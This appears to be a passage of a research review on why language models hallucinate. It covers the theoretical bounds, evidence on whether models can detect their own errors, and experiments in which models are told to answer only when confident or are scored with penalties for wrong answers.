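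Facts the model has seen only once matter, even though it could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's notebook belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next bird is a new species is also about a fifth. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues' proof treats the answers to unseen questions as if someone chose them after training had finished. It can do this because those answers are random and the model has no information about them. On those questions, no classifier can expect to do better than a coin toss.

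The full bound also subtracts a few corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case would be about 8%. With 100 million, the correction is about 1.5 points and the minimum rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the once-only share, so the bound can't be much stronger.

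That model memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This explains why adding abstentions to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Someone who writes that they don't know a person's birthday is reporting their own ignorance. A model that imitates them learns how often people write such things about that person, which has little to do with whether the date was in the model's training data. The theorem supports Ackermann and Emanuilov on this point, at least for models with no training beyond pretraining.

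### Testing the link with facts that appear once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026, Miao and Kearns tested whether hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear once. The test isn't entirely independent, because the paper lists "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology" as reviewers, presumably Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala.

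Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item by looking only at the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts appearing only once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate, here the share of generated statements that were false, rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why a 50% rate is compatible with the bound. They looked for the general relationship and found it, but didn't check the inequality strictly because the exact numbers varied too much between models and datasets.

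Ackermann and Emanuilov blame hallucination on the attention mechanism in transformers. Bigram models have no attention mechanism, yet they hallucinate in the predicted way, which suggests that the problem comes from learning arbitrary facts from limited data and isn't peculiar to transformers. Kalai and colleagues' theorem also doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the data. Miao and Kearns also repeated a small part of the training data to miscalibrate the models deliberately. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. With the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination,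 but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

So it is possible to reduce hallucination without teaching a model new facts, which weakens the inference from the second step of the objection to the fourth. But the 40% figure is for biographies the model wrote freely. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a particular detail, such as a named person's birthday, it was wrong about as often as before the repetition. The model had become more likely to write about facts it had learned well, but it hadn't become better at answering questions or learned to decline them.

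### Not knowing and making things up

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues already contains much of the reply to the symptom objection. It explains separately why falsehoods arise and why they persist. Pretraining explains why they arise. Developers use post-training partly to reduce hallucination, and it does reduce some kinds, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because accuracy-based tests reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe them as claiming that hallucination results primarily from bad incentives, which leaves out the half of the preprint about pretraining.

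On the usual definition, a gap in a model's knowledge also becomes a hallucination only when the model states something false. A model that never saw someone's birthday in training and answers "I don't know" still has the gap, but it hasn't given the user a false date. The second step of the objection can therefore be true without much weakening the case for rewarding abstention, because a scoring rule doesn't have to add knowledge to stop false claims.

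Rewarding abstention does have to get the model to abstain on the right questions. In their third step, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer's probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, and that a rare pattern and a missing fact both produce the same weak signal. Even if that is right, a weak signal would still be a good reason to abstain in both cases. A smoke alarm is useful without a concept of fire because smoke and fire tend to go together, and a model can likewise abstain well without a concept of ignorance. It needs an internal signal that tends to be weaker when its answer is wrong, which is a matter of discrimination. The next section looks at the evidence on whether models have one.

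Inviting a model to abstain may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This result fits two explanations. Ackermann and Emanuilov would say that the model couldn't tell it didn't know, while Kalai and colleagues would say that its training had rewarded guessing.

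### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Incentives or Ontology?* calls hallucination an "architectural inevitability". Kalai and colleagues reply to earlier claims of this kind with a counterexample. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only what those tools cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

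This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. It says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text, so δ is large and the lower bound no longer guarantees any errors. The theorem rules out a model that both matches the statistics of its training text and avoids errors, but post-training can move a model away from those statistics. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues accept that models which don't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated".

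Others have tried to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give two proofs. The first uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of infinite sets. It lists all possible models, pairs each with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than the model's answer. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. The second uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this for all programs, and Mohsin and colleagues infer that any language model will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

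Both proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must assert falsehoods. In the halting proof, the model may answer only 0 or 1, so it can't abstain. In the first proof, if a model says "I don't know", the construction makes some other answer the correct one and counts the abstention as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse a question it can't decide, though it would then be incomplete. The database and calculator are incomplete in this way, since they can't answer almost any question. The proofs also don't show how often a model would be wrong on questions that people actually ask.

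### The cost in breadth

Still, nobody would want the database and calculator as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues summarise Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either sometimes produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

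This makes the counterexample less impressive. It proves that a system can avoid hallucination completely, but that system gives up nearly all breadth to do so. A useful chatbot has to write about people, places and problems that its training data didn't cover in exactly that form, so it faces the trade-off. Miao and Kearns met a similar problem when they repeated training examples, and they warn that their models may become too inclined to bring up the repeated facts.

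Rewarding abstention could still be worthwhile, because the results concern only the complete absence of invalid output. A chatbot that made a third as many false claims would be a large improvement. The results also don't establish how many correct answers a model would have to withhold to achieve that reduction, which depends on how well it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

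### Errors that aren't gaps in knowledge

The birthday example suits the case for abstention because the model lacks a fact and could say so. Other errors don't fit as well.

Popular misconceptions are one example of errors that rewarding abstention may not prevent. The theorem assumes error-free training data, but real data contain many falsehoods, and models can repeat them. Unlike a one-off fact, a myth may appear thousands of times, and the model may give it a high probability. Stating an error penalty in the prompt won't help if the model's confidence in the myth is above the threshold for answering. Penalising the myth in training might help if the graders have the right answer, but it would do so by correcting the model's belief rather than by making it more cautious.

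Letter-counting errors are different because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. "I don't know" would have been a better answer than "3", but solving the problem took a model that could count the letters.

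Kalai and colleagues class letter counting as a "poor model" problem, and their theory allows for errors that come from a model's design. Their clearest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can use only the words "out of", so it has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If it has to complete both this sentence and the same sentence starting with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. Changing the score wouldn't help it choose correctly, so for errors like these, rewarding abstention seems to treat only a symptom.

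Invented references combine a pattern that models learn easily, the form of a citation, with arbitrary facts such as the title and year. Ackermann and Emanuilov count them among the signs of a structural fault, since a model can reproduce the form perfectly when no such work exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. A model can respond "I don't know" to a direct question like that, but abstaining in the middle of a long essay would mean leaving the reference out.

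The Aristotle prompt is even harder to explain if hallucination comes from missing knowledge. A model that gives the right dates when asked has the relevant facts but fails to use them. To answer correctly, it would need to reject the question's premise, and a rule about when to say "I don't know" addresses that only indirectly.

### What retrieval can and can't supply

If missing knowledge is the cause, a more direct treatment is to supply it. Retrieval does this by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt. Ackermann and Emanuilov tried it on their river questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, another Google model. The model got 50.1% right on its own and 89.5% with retrieval. The two runs used different numbers of questions, so the gain is approximate, but it is much larger than any they achieved with fine-tuning.

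That left about one answer in ten incorrect, and the retrieval system had no mechanism for abstaining. Better search would presumably reduce the remainder. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will stay unanswerable however good the search is, such as those about birthdays that nobody has published. Binary scoring still favours guessing on these questions. Retrieval leaves fewer questions that a model can't answer, and the scoring rule governs whether it guesses or abstains on those. A developer can use both remedies, but one who had to choose might reasonably pick retrieval for factual questions.

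Ackermann and Emanuilov argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that retrieval doesn't cure hallucination either. In their example, a model can retrieve Galileo's date of birth and still describe him as Aristotle's teacher. By their standard, almost any fix other than a new architecture or an external check leaves the cause in place.

### Two meanings of "cause"

Applying that standard shows that the two sides mean different things by "cause". Ackermann and Emanuilov mean the process that generates false statements, and they are right that a scoring rule doesn't remove it. For Kalai and colleagues, the cause that matters is whatever keeps false statements in finished models when developers could have trained many of them out. A scoring rule might well change that, but their theorem doesn't prove it would. The theorem covers pretraining, while their claim that leaderboards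 make hallucination persist is about how developers behave.

Only the third step of the objection is an empirical question. A theorem supports the first, the second is close to a truism, and the fourth follows only if the third is true in a strong form. The third step depends on whether anything a model computes can separate its correct claims from its false ones, which neither the theorem nor the oracle experiment measures. If the separation is poor, a model will have to withhold many correct answers for each false one it avoids, and rewarding abstention will mostly make the chatbot less useful.

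## Can a model tell what it does not know?

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Its developer wants it to say "I don't know" to 400 of the questions. If the model picks those 400 at random, it will withhold about 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones. About 40% of the answers it still gives will be wrong, the same share as before.

Now suppose something inside the model flags 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Withholding the flagged answers again removes 400, of which 280 are wrong and 120 are right, but only 20% of the remaining 600 are wrong. A perfect flag would leave no wrong answers. The last two columns of the table give the total score when each wrong answer loses L points.

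| What the model withholds | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong as share of answers given | Error rate (share of all questions) | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 40% | 40% | 200 | −600 |
| 400 at random | 360 | 240 | 40% | 24% | 120 | −360 |
| 400 by the imperfect flag | 480 | 120 | 20% | 12% | 360 | 120 |
| 400 by a perfect flag | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 600 | 600 |

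Random withholding lowers the error rate from 40% to 24% only because the model answers fewer questions. It also improves the score at L = 3, although a model that never answered would score higher, at zero. So neither a lower error rate nor a better penalised score shows that a model can tell what it doesn't know. Showing that requires comparing, at the same coverage, the share of given answers that are wrong.

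This example generalizes to a curve of error against coverage. To draw it, we rank the model's answers from most to least confident, let the model give only the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and record what share of the given answers are wrong. If the ranking is random, the curve is flat at 40%. If the ranking is perfect, the curve stays at zero until coverage reaches 60%, when the right answers run out, and then climbs to 40%. The imperfect flag falls between these two curves, with 20% of the given answers wrong at 60% coverage.

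Researchers often measure the quality of a ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The flag in the example has an AUROC of 0.75.

An error penalty determines where on its curve a model should stop, but only better discrimination between right and wrong answers lowers the curve. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer 2,000 trivia questions and judge its own answers. They released only the answers whose confidence was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. The model was overconfident, so it answered 71% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. After they rescaled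 its confidence to match its actual accuracy, it answered 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. Rescaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so it only moved the model along its curve.

Terven and colleagues then trained an add-on to the model to judge the same answers, which raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. Coverage rose to 31%, and only 14.5% of the answers the system gave were wrong. The add-on also improved the ranking on a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open. But the system gave few answers there, 43% of them were wrong, and it scored worse than a system that never answers. The confidence scale had been fitted on trivia and didn't transfer to NQ-Open.

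### Signs of doubt inside the model

One way to look for a signal is to ask the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) does this with a method called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word. Qwen3-14B's AUROC of 0.78 came from a version of this method. On NQ-Open, the same method's AUROC was only 0.65, so how well a model can judge its answers depends a lot on the questions.

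OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each option was right. After reinforcement learning they matched less well. Kalai and colleagues reprint this result in their preprint. The comparison measures calibration, so it does not show that post-training destroyed the model's ability to tell what it knew. If reinforcement learning had inflated all the probabilities but kept their order, discrimination would have been unchanged, and rescaling the probabilities could have restored calibration.

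In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) contributed to a response from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested their explanations by suppressing or activating those features. They found, unexpectedly, that the model declines to answer by default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, "known entity" circuits override this default, sometimes wrongly.

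In one example from a blog review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the name Michael Jordan activates the "known" features, which turn off the default refusal, and the model answers. In another, the name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, may be familiar enough to do the same even when the model lacks the detail the user wants. If this is right, the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact about the person. That would explain why models invent details about moderately famous people. But tracing a few prompts in one model doesn't show how often the circuit makes this mistake.

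Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar failure in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others are about a text that lacks the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. They called the difference between these scores the "commit-abstain margin", and its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

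The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. This rate ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models.

To find which parts of a model affect whether it answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the transformer's components, its attention heads and feed-forward layers. They trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, then added pressure to open every gate or to close every gate, and noted which ones did not move as pushed. In the median model, these gates belonged to about 5% of the components. Those that made answering more likely tended to be in earlier layers, while those that made abstaining more likely came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

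Strengthening the abstention components mostly traded one error for another. Amplifying them up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the circuit's activity declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. The reported averages imply that it still let the models answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, so most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. Still, the models contained information about whether a question was answerable that they didn't fully use when deciding whether to respond.

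These experiments leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the hallucinations in this debate are of that kind, such as a wrong date for a stranger's birthday. Detecting that a passage lacks a fact may be quite different from detecting that the model's own memory lacks it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on answerable questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether its answers to science and trivia questions were right. For errors that changed when the model answered the same question repeatedly, the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.96 across four models. Probes trained on one subject and tested on the other did nearly as well (0.86 to 0.92), so they weren't just learning which topics were hard.

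### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies from sample to sample. It did much worse on what they call self-consistent errors, where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 for these errors, compared with between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied.

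That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, because a measure of variation can't flag answers that don't vary. The probe results are more informative. The probes' AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.75 to 0.86 when they were trained on the same subject and 0.69 to 0.79 when they weren't. These errors therefore leave some trace inside the model, though a fainter one.

As models grow, a larger share of their errors may be self-consistent, the kind that is hardest to detect. Tan and colleagues found that in the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became rarer with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

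Two studies from 2026 report enough data to work out how much repeated sampling would help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counts a model's answer to a financial question as confident if eight resamples all agree with each other. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered graduate-level, four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond 50 times each. The table includes only unanimous answers from the first study and those with at least 80% agreement from the second. The last column, and the fourth column for the financial questions, are calculated from the reported figures.

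| Model and questions | Wrong, all answers | Answers kept | Wrong as share of answers kept | The same, with a perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 40% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 30% | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step, GPQA | 42% | 59% | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 77% | 48% | 38% |

Agreement helps in every row, but very little for GPT-4.1, where discarding the 23% of cases on which the model agreed with itself least would lower the share of wrong answers by only about four percentage points. Llama's row looks best, but that result requires withholding nearly two thirds of its answers. Qwen3-8B is more accurate than Llama, but it gave a unanimous wrong answer on 19% of the financial questions, compared with 5% for Llama.

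GPT-4.1's result needs some caution, partly because the runs came from 53 people on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. Ding repeated part of the comparison with a recorded version and 48 questions, and found the same high agreement and the same 48% accuracy. Some of the agreement also comes from a tendency to pick multiple-choice options in certain positions, which wouldn't affect an open question about someone's birthday.

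Ding also ran an exploratory check on newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found similar overconfidence in the strongest. The two smaller Claude models' confident errors coincided with GPT's more often than chance would predict. This makes agreement between different companies' models weaker evidence than it seems. Tan and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Both findings could be true, since 9.6% may still be more than chance.

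*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern on the American law school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer in all five attempts on 89–95% of 1,037 practice questions, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option every time. Using GPT-5's most common answer instead of its first corrected only 18 questions.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) suggests that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more uniform. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, so Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose in all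 ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two settings didn't fail on the same problems. Nine comparisons still had enough data when limited to problems that both settings got wrong at least twice, and the effect appeared in all nine. A user gets fewer wrong answers from a reasoning model, but asking again is less likely to expose one. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to give higher probability to right answers with reasoning off but to wrong answers with it on, so any confidence cut-off would have to be checked separately in each mode. These were mathematics and multiple-choice problems, and it isn't clear that errors of factual recall behave the same way.

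### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model can confidently give a wrong answer even when it has the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) started with factual questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put the same questions in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test, and the prompt contains spelling mistakes and the advice that guessing is better than not answering.

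Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first word of the answer, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that cut-off. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for randomly chosen errors, so they weren't just random slips.

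Overall, the models were still more certain of right answers than wrong ones, so certainty was a useful but imperfect signal. The 10–40% is also a share of a particular group of errors, which Simhi and colleagues deliberately induced with unusual prompts in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. We can infer little from it about how often an ordinary user would meet such an error. The test-taking prompt practically encourages guessing, so the results from the child's prompt are more convincing.

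The experiment does show that having a fact is separate from having a warning. *HACK* (2025) accordingly sorts hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty. An error penalty works well when a model lacks a fact but has a warning, because the model can abstain. If the model has the fact but confidently gives a different answer, it would pass any reasonable confidence threshold, and "I don't know" would be less useful than the answer it could have given.

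### A missing signal or an unused one

A model may give a false answer because it has no signal that the answer is wrong, or because it has such a signal and answers anyway. Scoring can plausibly correct the second failure directly, since a penalty for false answers makes it worthwhile to act on the signal. Without a signal, a penalty can only reduce false answers by making the model answer less often, which is no better than withholding answers at random.

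There is good evidence that models can sometimes detect that they don't know an answer but give one anyway. When the prompt in the *Nature* experiments told GPT-5-mini to always guess, its extra answers were right far less often than those it gave without that instruction. So it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and it gave those wrong answers once the prompt favoured guessing.

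DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are probably another case where a model's probabilities showed uncertainty that its answers didn't express. A model that gives a new date each time is unlikely to assign a high probability to any of them.

It is harder to show that a signal is missing, because a better probe might find one. Semantic entropy rates a self-consistent error as certain, but Tan and colleagues' probes could still detect many of these errors. However, a probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and the model may not be able to use the pattern the probe finds when deciding whether to answer, at least without further training. Tan and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that some self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training data. If so, the model may process a popular myth much as it processes a fact, and there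 may be little for a probe to find.

Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that a model has no access to its own ignorance. If they mean that nothing inside a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the probes and GPT-5-mini's abstentions are strong evidence against the claim. A weaker version holds up better. The signals seem to track things that usually go with knowledge, such as a familiar name or a single dominant answer, and they fail when those things don't match what the model knows. Whether that counts as real access to what is grounded is a philosophical question, and a developer can measure how error varies with coverage without settling it.

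The weaker version still matters for anyone who relies on a penalty. A stricter threshold first removes the wrong answers that the model gives less consistently, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it would repeat. For Qwen3-8B on the financial questions, unanimous answers already made up nearly two thirds of all errors. A user who doubted one of them and asked again would most likely get the same wrong answer.

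## Does telling a model to answer only when confident reduce false claims?

In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 made up three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The prompt didn't specify how confident the model had to be. Researchers have since tried more exact instructions, which give a percentage threshold or a points system, with mixed results.

Telling a model to answer only when confident works if it lowers the error rate among the questions the model still answers. A drop in the number of false claims isn't enough to show this, since withholding answers at random would also produce one.

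Some papers report only penalised scores, which allow a similar test. If a model that never answers would score zero, withholding a random third of a model's answers moves its score a third of the way to zero. Random withholding can therefore raise a negative score but can't make it positive, and it lowers a positive score.

### Stating the threshold in the question

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They tested two interventions. The first adds a rubric to the question, with a confidence threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 (error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, respectively). The second is an agreement check, which accepts an answer only if two samples from the model agree. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

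| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Agreement check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rubric raised the score of all four models. Their scores were already positive, so random withholding would have lowered them.

A better score doesn't have to mean fewer false claims, though, because a model can also gain by giving more right answers. Kalai and colleagues don't list the error rates with the rubric in their main results, but we can put an upper limit on them. A model presumably gets no more questions right when told to abstain below 50% confidence than when told to always guess. GPT-5 got 50% right with the rubric for always guessing, so its score of 0.18 at the 50% threshold means it got at most 32% of all questions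 wrong, compared with about 44% without a rubric. The same reasoning gives at most 27% for Grok 4, down from 47%, and at most 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, down from 28%.

For Opus 4.5 the limit is 32%, which is above the 30% it got wrong with no rubric, so its false claims may not have fallen. Without a rubric it left about a third of the questions unanswered, and a 50% threshold may have led it to answer some of them.

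With the rubric, the share of given answers that were wrong fell for every model, from 28% to at most 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 47% to at most 39% for GPT-5, from 49% to at most 36% for Grok 4, and from 45% to at most 41% for Opus 4.5. The improvement is substantial for GPT-5 and Grok 4 but could be very small for Gemini 3 Pro.

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 (thresholds of 75% and 90%), so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong at the 75% threshold, and more than a tenth at 90%. Telling a model to "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore doesn't guarantee that nine in ten of its answers will be right.

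The rubric can also increase false claims, as it did for GPT-5-mini. With the threshold at zero, meaning the model should always guess, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered every question, its error rate rose from 30% to 54%.

The experiment is a poor guide to which company's model is best. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that it isn't a controlled comparison. It also isn't certain which OpenAI model they used, because the article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 and gives the same total cost of $2,778.56. The guide also lists a cost of $154 for Opus 4.5 and at least $690 for each of the other models, which may mean that Opus did much less reasoning before it answered.

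### Answering only when two samples agree

In the agreement check, a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two responses are consistent. If they are, a program outside the model returns the first response. If not, the program returns "I don't know", so the model doesn't have to follow any instruction about confidence.

The next table shows the check's effect when the question contained no rubric. Each error rate is calculated from the article's rounded scores (accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1), so it could be off by about a percentage point.

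| Model | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Wrong as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

Checking answers against a second sample removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 but only between a seventh and a quarter of their right ones, which is good evidence of selectivity. Opus 4.5 kept two thirds of its wrong answers, perhaps because it had already declined many of the questions on which its samples would have disagreed. The remaining errors are mostly ones the model repeats, so a third sample would probably remove fewer errors than the second did.

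For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check improved the score much more than the rubric did. For the other two models, the rubric and the check did about equally well. Combining them was best for all four, but adding the rubric to the check raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points. The check also takes a lot of compute, since every question needs two answers and a comparison.

Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a leaderboard would encourage a developer to adopt such a check. A leaderboard that ranks by ordinary accuracy wouldn't, because the check lowers accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. With the rubric stated, the check helped at every penalty, including zero, where it raised accuracy by one or two points. But abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at zero they had the model pick the better of its two responses instead. This makes the gain at zero less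 striking, since picking the better of two answers might well raise accuracy on an ordinary test too.

### Models that ignore the penalty

Earlier models responded much less to stated risks. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), general academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the riskiest main setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal earned nothing. Telling the models these scoring rules raised the average score from −0.62 to −0.57 on MedQA, from −0.41 to −0.36 on MMLU and from −3.66 to −3.47 on GPQA. Refusing questions at random could have produced all three gains.

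Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme case, in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing is then always best, but the models refused only 6–42% of the GPQA questions. They had no trouble with the arithmetic, since they refused 93–99% of the time when the same payoffs were presented as a gamble with four options and no question. The models seemed unable to combine answering a question, judging their confidence and weighing the payoffs in one response.

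Wu and colleagues split the task into separate calls to the model for the answer, the confidence, and the decision to answer or refuse. With an error penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.15 to 0.48 on MedQA and from −0.12 to 0.33 on MMLU. Random refusals move a score toward zero, so they can't explain why the MedQA score rose or why the MMLU score ended above zero. On GPQA, GPT-4o went from −3.34 to −0.05, which is less impressive because a model that refused nearly everything would score about the same. Listing the three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. When the penalty for errors was low, splitting the task led the models to refuse some questions that were worth a guess.

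Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that newer models need help to answer only when confident. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 for wrong answers and asked for a confidence level with each answer. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

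The models' decisions to answer or abstain were often inconsistent with their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini gave an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Its choice to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. Wang and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to use that confidence and to abstain when it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

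They also applied the rule themselves, withholding each answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. They take the result as a sign that the models have useful information they don't act on, because at the high penalties it improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. This is weak evidence, since all ten scores were still negative and never answering would have scored zero. GPT-5-nano gained the most, going from −0.69 to −0.004, which is what one would expect if the rule withheld nearly all of its answers.

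It isn't clear why these models didn't respond to the penalty when the four in the *Nature* experiment responded to the rubric. There were several differences, and my best guess is that the wording explains it, but that hasn't been tested.

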